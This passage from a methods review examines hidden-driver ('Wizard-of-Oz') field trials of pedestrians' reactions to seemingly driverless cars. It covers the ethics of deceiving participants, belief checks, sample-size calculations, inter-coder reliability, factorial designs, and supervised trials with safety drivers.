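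Some teams have tested the same people before and after telling them about automation. Berge and colleagues did this with their cyclists, and the Gothenburg team did it in the garage. The informed encounters always come last because participants can't unlearn the explanation, and by then they have also had more practice. A second group that is never told about automation would show how much of any change comes from practice alone.

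Habibovic and colleagues recommend asking people before the experiment what they expect of automated vehicles, because expectations differ and probably affect ratings. But a questionnaire about self-driving cars reveals the subject of the study to participants who are not supposed to know it. The Delft team asked pedestrians about their trust in such cars at the end, when the encounters might already have changed their answers. One compromise is to ask a few weeks before the experiment and mix in questions about buses, bicycles and electric cars.

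### Deception, consent and debriefing

Stanford's research compliance office approved the hidden-driver study at Stanford. Rothenbücher and colleagues did not tell pedestrians about the cameras because the area was open to the public. Interviewers told people who stopped what the study was for, and only then asked for their consent. The team analysed the film of all 67 people, including the 37 it never interviewed, but in meetings and publications it showed pictures only of people who had agreed.

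An engineering faculty ethics committee approved a similar plan at Nottingham. Staff along the route wore high-visibility jackets and could describe the study in broad terms, but were told not to reveal whether the car was really driverless. The survey gave contact details for anyone with questions. Large and colleagues mention no later announcement to the hundreds of people who walked on without stopping.

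Recruited participants sign a consent form beforehand, but the form can't describe what the researchers are hiding. In Delft, the written debriefing for the pedestrians explained the aim and the measurements but didn't mention the joystick. The experimenter answered honestly when anyone asked whether the car was a real automated vehicle, but people who suspected nothing had no reason to ask. Berge and colleagues, however, told each of the cyclists at the end how the car had been controlled.

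Habibovic and colleagues told participants about the wizard after the experiment had finished, for instance by email. This kept the method secret during the trial, which matters when participants share a campus and may talk. It also spared participants from learning face to face that they had been fooled. The researchers saw no sign that anyone was offended, but people who feel foolish may not reply to an email. The team would be more likely to hear complaints if it invited participants to phone with questions.

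A team has no contact details for passers-by, but it could still explain the set-up to them after the trial. It could put up notices at the crossing when the trial ends, and give everyone it interviews a card with the address of a web page that will carry the explanation from that day.

### Objections to deceiving the public

The basic objection is that people cannot agree to take part in an experiment they don't know about. Habibovic and colleagues also cite worries that people may feel embarrassed when they learn the truth and that, until then, they can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Riek and Howard, in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, argue that people should have the same rights and protections when dealing with robots as with each other.

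Deception on a street could also put people at risk later. The Nottingham driver gave way to every pedestrian who wanted to cross. Someone who believed the car was automated and was never told otherwise may have concluded that driverless cars always stop, and may step out in front of one that doesn't. This is a good reason to tell people soon after the trial that a person was driving.

In *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) describe problems that arose when researchers misled children about whether a robot was acting by itself, and ask how this might affect children's trust. Those children had knowingly joined a study, but a hidden-driver car near a school would mislead children who had not joined one and whose parents had not agreed, so a planner should choose another site.

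Researchers reply that the risks are ordinary. RISE Viktoria, the institute to which several of the Gothenburg researchers belonged, assessed the later experiments itself and concluded that participants faced no more danger than in everyday traffic, and that the regional ethics authority did not need to review the work. This is a fair defence of a car that approaches gently and stops, but a weaker one of the deliberately jerky driving at Stanford. The argument about public places is also limited, because it may justify watching a street but not staging an alarming event there.

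Researchers can also argue that the deception is necessary. Li, Currano and colleagues, in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, tested a hidden-driver car with 130 people in the Netherlands and concluded that the method works in Europe. They also found that people have the impression that the car is automated only if the driver is hidden. This justifies hiding the driver during the trial, but not withholding the truth afterwards.

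Ethics boards may overlook the driver. *Wizard of Awwws*, a human-robot interaction paper, points out that review boards look for risks to participants but generally not for psychological effects on the researchers. A costumed driver has to steer towards strangers, sometimes unsettle them on purpose, and cope with anyone who gets angry. The driver should be free to call off any run without giving a reason.

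### Reporting what the wizard did

Deceiving people is harder to justify if the study is described too poorly for anyone to use. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI) from 2001 to 2011. About 91% limited what the wizard could do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could perceive. 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand, and 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors.

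Riek therefore proposed a list of questions for authors to answer, including what instructions participants received, what they expected before and after the experiment, and whether the simulation convinced them. It also covers how many wizards took part, how they trained, whether they knew the hypothesis, and how the team dealt with deliberate and accidental errors.

Answering these questions exposes a study's weaknesses but doesn't remove them. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot study that used the guidelines, the only wizard was the main researcher, who knew the hypotheses. He followed a script and practised in a pilot study, and the team left out or annotated data affected by his mistakes. Readers can judge the remaining risk of bias. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), the experimenter only selected preprogrammed movements, so the arm moved the same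 way for everyone.

A driver in a costume can't do that, so researchers reporting a car trial should answer the question about errors with logged speeds and braking points. Large and colleagues describe how their driver trained, but they recorded no such data. They acknowledge that the braking may have depended on when each pedestrian arrived.

### Asking open questions first

A belief check can easily create the belief it is meant to measure. If an interviewer asks "Could you tell that there was no driver?", a pedestrian who noticed nothing now knows the answer and may say yes. The Stanford interviewers therefore started broadly and became more specific:

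1. They asked the person to describe the experience at the crosswalk.
2. They asked what the person had observed about the car, and whether anything about it was special.
3. They asked how the person thought the car was moving.
4. Only then did they ask whether it had been moving on its own, and whether the person could tell that there was no driver.

The next question was whether "the fact that the car was autonomous" had influenced the person's behaviour. Asking it any earlier would have spoiled the belief check, because its wording implies that the car was autonomous.

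Open questions miss some people who noticed something but didn't mention it, as probably happened with the Delft cyclists. A team should ask both open and direct questions, and report separately how many people brought up automation themselves and how many agreed when asked about it.

It should also separate seeing the empty seat from believing that a computer was driving. At Stanford, 24 of the 30 people interviewed said they had noticed there was no driver, but 26 thought the car was driving itself. At least two people therefore thought the car was driving itself without being sure the seat was empty, perhaps because of the stickers. Two others suspected remote control. Someone who sees an empty seat and suspects remote control is reacting to the missing driver, but not to a computer.

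One researcher sorted all the Stanford answers into categories. A second person should do the same independently, without knowing how each pedestrian crossed, because many answers will be ambiguous.

### How many people believed it

| Trial | What people heard beforehand | Believed the car drove itself | Not sure | Did not believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Nothing | 26 of 30 (87%) | 2 | 2 |
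| Nottingham | Nothing | 33 of 64 (52%) | 20 | 11 |
| Delft, pedestrians | That the study was about pedestrians and vehicles | 9 of 20 (45%), of whom 8 only for some encounters | 2 | 9 |
| Gothenburg, street | That they would interact with a vehicle | All 13, according to the researchers | None reported | None reported |
| Gothenburg, garage | The same, then partway through that the car sometimes drove itself | All 24, according to the researchers | None reported | None reported |

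Large and colleagues report that over 80% of their respondents answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether the car was driving on its own. They later describe this group as people who did not believe that someone was driving the car manually. The "yes" answers make up 52%, and the 20 people who were not sure bring the total to 83%. But a person who isn't sure may well suspect a driver, so 83% is an upper limit on the share who did not believe there was one.

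The Gothenburg researchers used a different standard, counting pedestrians as convinced if they did not suspect a wizard. On the street, most pedestrians suspected neither a wizard nor automation. The researchers write in one place that all 24 people in the garage believed they were meeting an automated vehicle, and in another that "a great majority" believed it was in automated mode when the apparent driver was reading. These figures show that the disguise worked, but not that everyone thought a computer was driving.

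The Delft team asked its question only once, after all 20 encounters, because asking earlier might have prompted participants to guess who was driving each time. So nobody knows which encounters convinced the eight people who thought the car sometimes drove itself. For example, the "self-driving" signs may have convinced them while the newspaper did not. Wind made four of the recorded answers inaudible.

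The Stanford car may have convinced more people because it carried a mock scanner and stickers announcing that it was autonomous. The Nottingham team added lights and project logos but nothing that called the car driverless, and the Delft pedestrians could see two people in the front seats. The Stanford pedestrians also spoke to a researcher right after crossing and may have been reluctant to tell the car's owners that they doubted it, while the Nottingham respondents could fill in the survey later. With so many differences between the trials, we can't tell from the rates which way of staging a car is most convincing.

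The samples are also small. With 30 interviews at Stanford, the true share of believers could be from about 70% to 95%. With 64 respondents at Nottingham, it could be from about 40% to 63%, even if those respondents were typical of everyone who saw the car.

### What doubters do to the results

If some pedestrians don't believe that the car is automated, a trial will usually underestimate the effect of automation. Suppose that believers wait half a second longer before crossing in front of a car that seems to drive itself, while everyone else treats it as an ordinary car. The average over both groups is then smaller than half a second:

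observed effect = true effect × share who believe

The smaller the effect, the more people a team needs to detect it. The number grows with one over the square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people. A team can therefore work out how many people it needs to make up for the doubters:

people needed = people needed if everyone believes ÷ (share who believe)²

The following table applies this to the Stanford and Nottingham rates, for a trial that would need 100 people if everyone believed.

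| Who counts as a believer | Share | A true delay of 0.5 seconds appears as | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, "yes" | 87% | 0.43 seconds | 133 |
| Nottingham, "yes" and everyone not sure | 83% | 0.41 seconds | 146 |
| Nottingham, "yes" and half of those not sure | 67% | 0.34 seconds | 222 |
| Nottingham, "yes" only | 52% | 0.26 seconds | 376 |

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how "not sure" answers are counted. Compared with a perfectly convincing trial, a planner who relies on the 83% figure would recruit about 1.5 times as many people, but the trial would need 3.8 times as many if the people who weren't sure behaved as they would around any car. The best protection against recruiting too few is a pilot study with the same car on the same street, followed by a belief check.

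The calculation assumes that doubters don't react to the car, which is often wrong. In Gothenburg, people who took the newspaper reader for a real driver felt unsafe because the driver was reading. Suppose believers wait 0.2 seconds longer when they see the newspaper and doubters wait 0.6 seconds longer. With 52% believers, the average delay is about 0.4 seconds, twice the effect on believers. Dividing it by 52% to correct for the doubters would give almost 0.8 seconds, about four times the true 0.2 seconds. If believers and doubters react in opposite directions, the average can be close to zero.

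The calculation also fails when one version of the car is more convincing than another. A light display may change how people cross just by convincing them that the car is driving itself, whatever its message. To check for this, a team needs a belief rate for each version. Large and colleagues give a single rate for all their respondents, each of whom answered about one of the three displays, so we can't tell how many people believed the car was driving itself when it had no display.

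Finally, people report their beliefs after the encounter. A pedestrian may notice the empty seat only halfway across the road, too late for it to affect when they set off, and then tell an interviewer that the car was driving itself. Asking when they first noticed the empty seat helps, but video of where they were looking helps more.

### Why not to drop the doubters

Excluding everyone who failed the belief check can create a difference that doesn't exist. Large and colleagues think that most of their doubters were young men, students who walked out to the car together and looked in from the side, where they saw the driver's arms. Two others followed the car to where it waited between runs. From the second day, staff kept curious people away. The doubters were thus probably among the boldest and most curious pedestrians, and excluding them would make the public look more cautious than it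 is.

Dropping participants who discover the hidden driver most distorts the comparison with a visible driver. Suppose the seemingly empty seat has no effect on crossing. In both conditions, one pedestrian in five stops to inspect the car and sets off after two seconds, and the rest set off after one, so the average is 1.2 seconds. If the people who inspect the seemingly empty seat discover the driver and the team drops them, the average in that condition falls to 1.0 seconds. The average with a visible driver stays at 1.2 seconds, because the inspectors there had nothing to discover and are kept. The empty seat then appears to make people set off 0.2 seconds sooner.

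The main analysis should therefore include everyone, whatever they believed, and compare them by which version of the car they met. A second analysis can cover believers only, if the team decides before the first run how to classify people who are unsure or suspect remote control. Before attributing any difference between the two analyses to belief, the team should check the video to see whether the doubters came closer to the car or watched it for longer than other people.

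## Designing the comparison and analysing the encounters

A belief check shows whether pedestrians thought a computer was driving, but not which feature of the car they reacted to. A car staged as driverless usually differs from the traffic around it in several ways. It appears to have no driver, it may carry sensors and signs, it moves differently, and most pedestrians have never encountered one. If pedestrians wait longer in front of it than in front of other cars, any of these differences could be the reason.

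### What differs besides the driver

A car's appearance alone can change how willing pedestrians are to cross. In *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation*, Dey, Martens and colleagues showed 60 people videos of a BMW 3 Series and a Renault Twizy, a tiny electric two-seater. The study varied how the cars drove and whether participants understood them to be automated. The futuristic-looking car gave people less confidence about crossing and was easier to pass off as automated. A team that adds a laser scanner to make its car more convincing may therefore cause pedestrians to wait longer just because of how the car looks.

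Driving style also varies between trials. For their Stanford trial, Rothenbücher and colleagues trained the driver to accelerate safely but in a way that would attract pedestrians' attention. The Nottingham driver braked and accelerated gently and gave way to everyone. A pedestrian could reasonably be wary of the first car and relaxed about the second, even though both stood in for an automated vehicle.

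Novelty is harder to deal with. The Stanford team designed its trial as a "breaching experiment", in which researchers break a social norm and watch how unsuspecting people cope. People typically look to others for a sign that something is odd, try to smooth things over with a joke, or show embarrassment or anger. These are reactions to a surprise, and someone who has met the car every morning for three weeks may no longer be surprised.

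A team can estimate the effect of novelty by driving the car on one street for several weeks and comparing the same people's early and late encounters. It can also add a car that looks just as strange but has a visible driver, such as one with a large sculpture on its roof. If pedestrians slow down and stare at that car too, curiosity explains part of their reaction to the apparently driverless one.

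### A two-by-two design

A team can separate the effect of the driver's apparent absence from the effect of the car's movement by testing the same car in four conditions. The driver is either visible or hidden, and drives either like an ordinary motorist or to a machine-like profile with set speeds and braking points. The street, the wizard and the car's appearance stay the same in all four. The crossing onset times below are invented to show how the analysis works.

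| | Ordinary driving | Machine-like driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver visible | 2.0 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Driver hidden | 2.2 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

Hiding the driver adds 0.2 seconds when the car drives ordinarily, and machine-like driving adds 0.6 seconds when the driver is visible. If these effects simply added up, the time would be 2.8 seconds, but pedestrians take 3.1 seconds when the car has both features. The extra 0.3 seconds is an interaction, meaning that each feature has a larger effect when the other is present. Pedestrians may tolerate odd braking as long as they can see who is responsible for it.

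Researchers who compared only an ordinary car with a fully staged driverless one would find a delay of 1.1 seconds. They might attribute all of it to the empty seat, which accounts for 0.2 seconds by itself.

In a trial where each person meets one version, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large overall effect of hiding the driver. A team that can't recruit that many should still run all four versions, because doing so separates the two main effects. But if it detects no interaction, it should not conclude that none exists.

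The Stanford report describes no comparison car with a visible driver. The Nottingham and Virginia Tech teams used hidden-driver cars with their external displays switched off as baselines. This comparison can show what a display adds to a car that already seems driverless, but not what the missing driver changes. After its first trial, the Virginia Tech team (Rossi Alvarez and colleagues) proposed adding two human-operated cars as a "true baseline", but the baseline in its next trial was again only hidden-driver cars with their displays off.

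On a closed site, the car with a dummy wheel and mirror film suits a two-by-two trial. On a public street, the team will probably need a seat costume, and should check from logged speeds that the driver followed the same speed profile with and without it. The team should also run all four versions in random order within each short block, so that a lunchtime rush does not affect only one version.

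"Self-driving" stickers complicate the design because, when the driver is visible, a car with them looks like a prototype with a safety driver. Leaving the stickers off all four versions avoids this. A team that wants to measure the stickers' effect needs eight versions, each of the four with and without stickers.

### What each measure misses

In 2019, Moore and colleagues wrote that methods and metrics for studying pedestrians around automated vehicles were not yet fully established. Teams choose their own, which can determine the result.

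The critical gap is useful for describing decisions about a car that keeps coming, but not about one that slows, because the gap in seconds is distance divided by speed. A car ten metres away is 1.4 seconds away at 25 km/h but 7.2 seconds away at 5 km/h. A pedestrian who steps out in front of the slower car may have accepted a long gap or may have seen that the car was giving way. Teams should therefore calculate critical gaps only from encounters in which the car does not yield. They can't let participants walk out in front of such a car, so participants have to signal what they would have done, and a wrong signal puts them in no danger.

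Crossing onset time can be measured only for people who cross in front of the car. Suppose eight of ten pedestrians set off after two seconds, and the other two wait eight seconds until the car has gone. If the team drops those two, the average is 2.0 seconds, but with them it is 3.2. The most uneasy people are the most likely to wait, so dropping them hides the effect the team is looking for. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can keep these people in the data as "still waiting" when the car left.

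Eye-tracking glasses can record gaze, but wearing them reminds people that researchers are studying where they look. Video is less intrusive but usually shows only head turns, which don't distinguish a look at the driver's seat from a look at a display. A long look may reflect interest, doubt or fear. Recording has to cover the whole encounter. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite an observational study in which over half of pedestrians did not look for vehicles after reaching the kerb, but all looked at oncoming vehicles while crossing.

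Path changes, such as walking behind the car, are easy to see on video but rare, and how often they happen depends on the site. Walking round the car takes a few extra steps at a parking lot exit, but at a zebra crossing it means leaving the marked crossing, which people may avoid however uneasy they feel.

Ratings and interviews can pick up unease that doesn't show in behaviour, but researchers can collect them only afterwards and only from people who agree to answer. The questions can also change the encounters that follow. In the first Virginia Tech study, the moderator asked questions after every encounter. According to the team's slides, 15 of the 40 participants noticed the light patterns on the first trial and 29 on the second. Some participants probably looked harder because the questions had made them curious.

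Most pedestrian trials leave out mental effort. Two pedestrians may start crossing at the same moment although one had to work much harder to predict what the car would do. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, include effort in a framework for testing how automated cars interact with human drivers. In a driving simulator, they measured drivers' sense of safety while merging, their opinion of the other car's driving, their workload and whether the merge succeeded. They compared the results with merges between two human drivers, the kind of baseline that the display trials lacked. They also describe having participants use a joystick to report how safe they feel during the encounter, which ties each answer to a moment but may distract them from the road.

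### Turning video into numbers

A coding scheme lists the behaviours that researchers look for in video and defines each one so that different people record it the same way. Large and colleagues adapted an existing scheme for traffic encounters. Their coders started when a pedestrian was waiting at the road or walking towards it to cross, and stopped when the pedestrian had crossed. They counted a look of less than a second as a glance and a longer one as a stare. They also recorded hand gestures, phones, headphones, whether the pedestrian was in a group, and whether the pedestrian kept pace, sped up, slowed, stopped or went behind the car.

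Three researchers each coded one day of footage. A second person also coded the footage of one of the four versions of the car from each day, a quarter of the total. The two coders agreed on 80% of codes for the first day, 72% for the second and 79% for the third, all above the 70% minimum that the team had adopted from earlier work.

Percentages like these can flatter the coders, because two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

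kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each record at random that 80% of pedestrians kept their pace. They will agree 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If coders with these rates actually agree 77% of the time, kappa is only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The Nottingham figure covers many behaviours, some of them rare, so the overall percentage is not enough to calculate its kappa. Teams should report agreement for each behaviour.

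For their first trial, Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.486 between two coders and called the reliability strong. At that correlation, one coder's numbers account for about a quarter of the variation in the other's. Correlation is also the wrong measure here, because a coder who always counted one glance too many would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. For the follow-up, the team reported a kappa of 0.569 and called it moderate. If both coders judged about 80% of participants willing to cross, they agreed on roughly 86% of cases.

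Random coding errors make real differences look smaller. If coders misclassify 10% of the pedestrians who hesitated and 10% of those who didn't, a true difference of ten percentage points between two versions of the car shrinks to eight. Errors are a bigger problem when the coder knows which version the pedestrian met and expects it to work. A camera that films pedestrians from inside the car can keep the display out of the picture, so the coder need not know which version was used.

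### Three displays on a Nottingham campus

The largest of these campus trials shows how much the findings depend on the comparison. Large and colleagues drove a hidden-driver Nissan Leaf round a circuit of the university campus with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The car had a panel of blue-green lights on the front of the bonnet and a matching strip above the windscreen. A researcher in the back seat changed the display by hand when the car approached a crossing, when a pedestrian was noticed and when the car gave way.

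The team compared three designs with a version with no display. The first was a cartoon face whose eyes moved from side to side before it smiled and a speech bubble read "I'm giving way". The second used only the strip, on which a light like a single eye scanned the road and blinked when the car was giving way. The third combined the scanning light with a picture of a car and the words "Giving way". Each design showed what the car was doing without telling the pedestrian what to do.

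The team filmed on three days, running all four versions each day, and coded about 32 minutes of footage for each version.

| Display | Pedestrians filmed | Average time looking at the car | Made a hand gesture | Survey respondents who trusted the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with speech bubble | 276 | 2.9 seconds | 9% | 12 of 23 |
| Scanning light only | 74 | 1.9 seconds | 22% | 5 of 18 |
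| Car picture and text | 71 | 2.3 seconds | 18% | 16 of 23 |
| None | 99 | 1.9 seconds | 9% | Not asked |

Almost everyone crossed in front of the car, and only four of the 520 people went behind it. Over 80% kept their pace in every version. People took 8.5 seconds on average to walk across when they saw the face, 8.0 when they saw the car picture and 7.6 when there was no display. The researchers think people took longer with the face because it made them curious, since respondents found its message clear.

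Another possible explanation is the number of pedestrians. The team gave each version the same amount of time, but nearly four times as many people met the face as met the car picture. The face must have been on show when the crossings were busier, or have drawn people to the car. People walk more slowly in a crowd, and friends who stop to point at a car delay each other. The team expressed its results per pedestrian, but that doesn't remove this difference. Showing the versions in short, randomly ordered blocks would have spread the busy periods more evenly between them.

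The statistics for crossing time are also weaker than they look. They cover at most 214 crossings, not all 520 people. With that many crossings and a typical spread of about two seconds, a half-second difference between the face and the car picture should give a p-value of roughly 0.06 or more, but the paper reports 0.02. The larger difference between the face and no display is more believable.

The driver was talking to the person working the display and could have braked differently for some designs. The team did not record the car's speed or braking, so readers can't check. The designs also differed in both position and content. The two displays that people understood best both used the bonnet panel and English text, so the trial can't show whether the face's eyes and smile mattered.

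Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 had not noticed a display before deciding, 17 had, and one was unsure. Only ten said a display had influenced them. Because the sample is small, the true share who had not noticed could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%. It was probably higher among pedestrians in general, who had paid less attention to the car than the respondents had.

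People who don't notice a display in time dilute its average effect, just as doubters do. If only 40% notice, a team needs about six times as many people to detect that effect as it would if everyone noticed. Respondents mentioned the car's speed 25 times, its distance 18 times and the display ten times when asked what had mattered most. Yet most said that future automated vehicles should communicate through gestures, lights, sounds or similar signals, so what people want from future cars is a poor guide to what they use at a crossing.

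Hand gestures are also hard to interpret. Of the 63 people who made one, 47 seemed to be thanking the car or its driver. Some may have believed a person was driving, and others may have thanked a machine out of habit.

### Two seemingly driverless cars at once

Most trials of external displays have used one automated vehicle, but a pedestrian on a real street may have to watch several. Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues tested two on a closed track at Virginia Tech. Each car had a driver in a seat costume, and light bars in the grille and above the windscreen. The bars stayed lit while the car was driving, flashed from the outside inwards when it was about to stop, and blinked three times before it set off. One car's lights were brighter in some directions than the other's, so the team fitted diffusers and filters until the two cars' lights roughly matched.

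Each of the 40 participants watched 18 runs, some from the roadside and some from the passenger seat of an ordinary car. Nobody explained the lights. At the roadside, participants stepped into a box marked with cones whenever they would have crossed and out of it when they would not.

Between 78% and 87% were willing to cross, depending on the colour and position of the lights, but these differences were not statistically significant. The traffic situation mattered more, with about 73% willing when one car turned right, compared with about 82% and 84% in the two situations where cars drove straight on. The statistics for crossing decisions match a sample of 31 people, although 40 took part. The test comparing the situations also appears to have treated each person's two runs as coming from different people, which overstates the evidence.

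Participants said they struggled to watch two sets of lights and concentrated on the car they thought more dangerous. In the right-turn runs, they looked at the turning car about 0.9 times on average and at the other about 0.2 times. They missed the short blinking signal while they turned from one car to the other. After 16 runs, 25 of the 40 understood all three patterns, the most at any point.

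The researchers also report fewer glances when two cars crossed the participant's path (1.8) than when one did (2.2), and suggest that people fixed on the bigger threat. But the lower two-car average comes from combining two unlike situations, the right turn (about 0.9 glances) and the straight crossing (about 2.6). When both cars drove straight on, people looked more often than they did with one car.

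Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues (2023), in *Allusion 2*, simplified the display to two patterns, driving and yielding. Another 40 people each watched 12 runs in four situations. Both cars had white lights, or one had white and the other amber, or the lights were off. Having the lights on did not significantly change participants' willingness to cross, and they said they relied mainly on speed and distance. Some thought the different colours meant different actions. The share of participants who understood the patterns peaked at 65%, after 11 runs.

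The way the team measured willingness may explain part of this result. It counted participants as willing if they stepped into the box at least once during a run, and both cars yielded in every run. Somebody who stepped in while a car was still far away therefore counted the same as somebody who waited until it had stopped. A display that helped people decide two seconds sooner would not have changed this measure. The team also filmed when each participant stepped in, and those times would be a more sensitive test.

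In both trials the costumed drivers also switched the lights by hand, so the signal could come slightly before or after braking. The researchers recommend wiring the lights to the brake pedal and the speedometer.

### What small numbers can show

Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs takes many encounters. At Stanford, two of the 67 people (3%) avoided the front of the car. The 95% interval is about 0.8% to 10%, using Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small counts. At Nottingham, four of the 520 people (0.8%) went behind the car, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2%. The two intervals overlap, so the trials are not enough to show that Stanford's jerkier car made more people avoid its front. Both intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because people who cross in a group tend to do the same thing.

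The same arithmetic shows how little a trial without accidents reveals about safety. If 67 encounters pass without a collision, the trial rules out only collision rates above about 4.4%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/67) = 0.044

Observing 67 encounters without a collision would not rule out a rate of one collision in every 25 encounters, which would be catastrophic on any street. In larger trials with no collisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is roughly three divided by the number of encounters, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. Scarì and colleagues note that many experiments instead count intrusions into a safety zone around the vehicle. These happen more often than collisions, but researchers have to show that they predict collisions.

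For averages, it helps to let each person meet every version of the car, since everyone then serves as their own control. The smallest effect that such a trial can reliably detect is about:

2.8 ÷ √(number of people)

"Reliably" here means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The answer is measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's scores for two versions. For 24 people, as in Delft and the Swedish garage, the formula gives 0.57, or about 0.6 after a correction for small samples.

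How many seconds that is depends on how consistent people are. Suppose critical gaps vary from person to person by 1.5 seconds, as they did in Delft. If people who want a long gap in front of one version nearly always want a long one in front of the other (a correlation of 0.8), the differences between their two gaps vary by about 0.95 seconds. If people are less consistent (a correlation of 0.5), the differences vary by 1.5 seconds.

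| People, each meeting both versions | Smallest reliable effect (standard deviations) | In seconds, consistent people | In seconds, less consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.3 |

If each person met only one version, as passers-by often do, a trial would need nearly 400 people per version to detect a difference of 0.3 seconds. Field trials with recruited participants are rarely large enough to detect effects of this size. For *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), researchers in Japan recruited 20 people, 16 of them men, to cross in front of an automated vehicle over three days.

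Each repeated encounter with the same person adds less information than the one before. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), ten people on a campus in Linz, Austria, each crossed the path of a vehicle on a fixed track 12 times, for a total of 120 crossings. But a person who is cautious in one crossing tends to be cautious in the others. If half of the variation in some measure comes from stable differences between people, the 120 crossings give about as much information as 18 independent ones for estimating how the public behaves. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by giving each person their own baseline.

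In research on personal traits, adding encounters does not make up for having few participants. The literature table in *Wait or cross?* (2026) includes a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people, in which trust in automated vehicles was not significantly related to crossing, and an online survey of 589 people in China, in which people with more trust were more willing to cross. The studies differed in many ways, but the difference in sample size alone could explain the disagreement. A correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant with 20 people, but only 0.08 with 589.

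A non-significant result should be reported with a confidence interval showing which effects remain possible. Even if 62 different people had judged each display in the first Virginia Tech trial, the team could have reliably detected only differences of about 20 percentage points or more between two displays. The team found no effect of colour or position on crossing, but this rules out only large effects.

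### How hard the car brakes

Field trials also cover a narrow range of driving. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) notes that real-world studies keep speeds low for safety. Its experiment used virtual reality instead, so the automated cars could be defensive, normal or aggressive. Participants' bonus payments depended on crossing quickly and keeping their distance from the cars, which gave them a reason to hurry that a campus trial lacks.

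A planner can compare a trial with ordinary traffic by calculating how hard the car brakes. If it slows steadily to a stop:

braking = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

| Stop | Braking | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 km/h over 15 metres | 0.37 m/s² | 9 seconds |
| From 12 km/h over 7 metres, as in the Swedish garage | 0.8 m/s² | 4.2 seconds |
| From 30 km/h over 15 metres | 2.3 m/s² | 3.6 seconds |
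| From 50 km/h over 40 metres | 2.4 m/s² | 5.8 seconds |

The first car brakes about six times more gently than the last two, which brake as cars ordinarily do in a city. It loses only 1.3 km/h each second, so a pedestrian may not see at first that it is slowing. A light that signals yielding could help more in those first seconds than it would on a car that visibly brakes. But the pedestrian has nine seconds to decide and is in little danger from a mistake, so hesitating does little harm and the light may not matter at all.

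A team that tests a display only at 12 km/h can't tell which of these would hold at 30 km/h. It should run at least two braking profiles, one close to normal city driving, and test the harder one on a closed site or in virtual reality. In the second Virginia Tech trial, drivers started braking at cones 100 yards from the participant in three of the four situations, and in the fastest they braked at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²). That is close to an emergency stop, so the trial left out most of the braking that pedestrians see every day.

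## Trials of real automation with a safety driver on board

In a supervised trial, a computer detects the pedestrian, plans what to do and works the brakes, so pedestrians experience the system's real timing and mistakes. In a Wizard-of-Oz trial, where a driver might brake at a cone, they see only the braking that a researcher has chosen. The safety driver in a supervised trial affects how pedestrians feel, what the car does and what the researchers can learn.

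The main reason to run such a trial is to observe the software's mistakes. A wizard recognises a person at the kerb at once and can usually tell whether they mean to cross, but software may not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the hypothetical example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk who isn't trying to cross. A wizard would have to script that hesitation. Scarì and colleagues argue that disguised cars reveal little about how human drivers interact with real automated vehicles, because a person controls the disguised car.

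The prototype's computer also keeps a precise record. The UK Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) for automated vehicle trials recommends recording speed, braking, position, driving mode and the time of every intervention at least ten times a second. At that rate, a car at 30 km/h travels 0.8 metres between records, so a team can tell where braking began to within about a metre.

### The person pedestrians see

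A safety driver looks like the attentive driver in the experiments on distracted and absent drivers, so pedestrians in a supervised trial probably report feeling safer than they would if the same car had nobody in it. The safety driver probably has less effect on crossing times, at least when the car slows steadily.

The Department for Transport advises safety drivers to look where a driver normally would, so that they don't distract other road users. This makes an automated car hard to tell from an ordinary one, and a pedestrian who takes it for an ordinary car is reacting only to how it moves. Researchers therefore need to check whether pedestrians thought the car was automated in a supervised trial as much as in a trial with a disguised car.

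Hiding a safety driver is riskier than hiding a wizard. A wizard knows when the car will brake because he does the braking, whereas a safety driver has to notice that the software has missed something and then react. A restricted view therefore delays a safety driver more. The UK code also requires a full view of the road ahead, which a seat costume is unlikely to give.

### The Alcalá crosswalk study

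In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues at the University of Alcalá in Spain hid the backup driver of a self-driving car behind the sun visor, so pedestrians couldn't make eye contact. They told every participant that the driver was on board for legal reasons and would step in only to prevent imminent harm.

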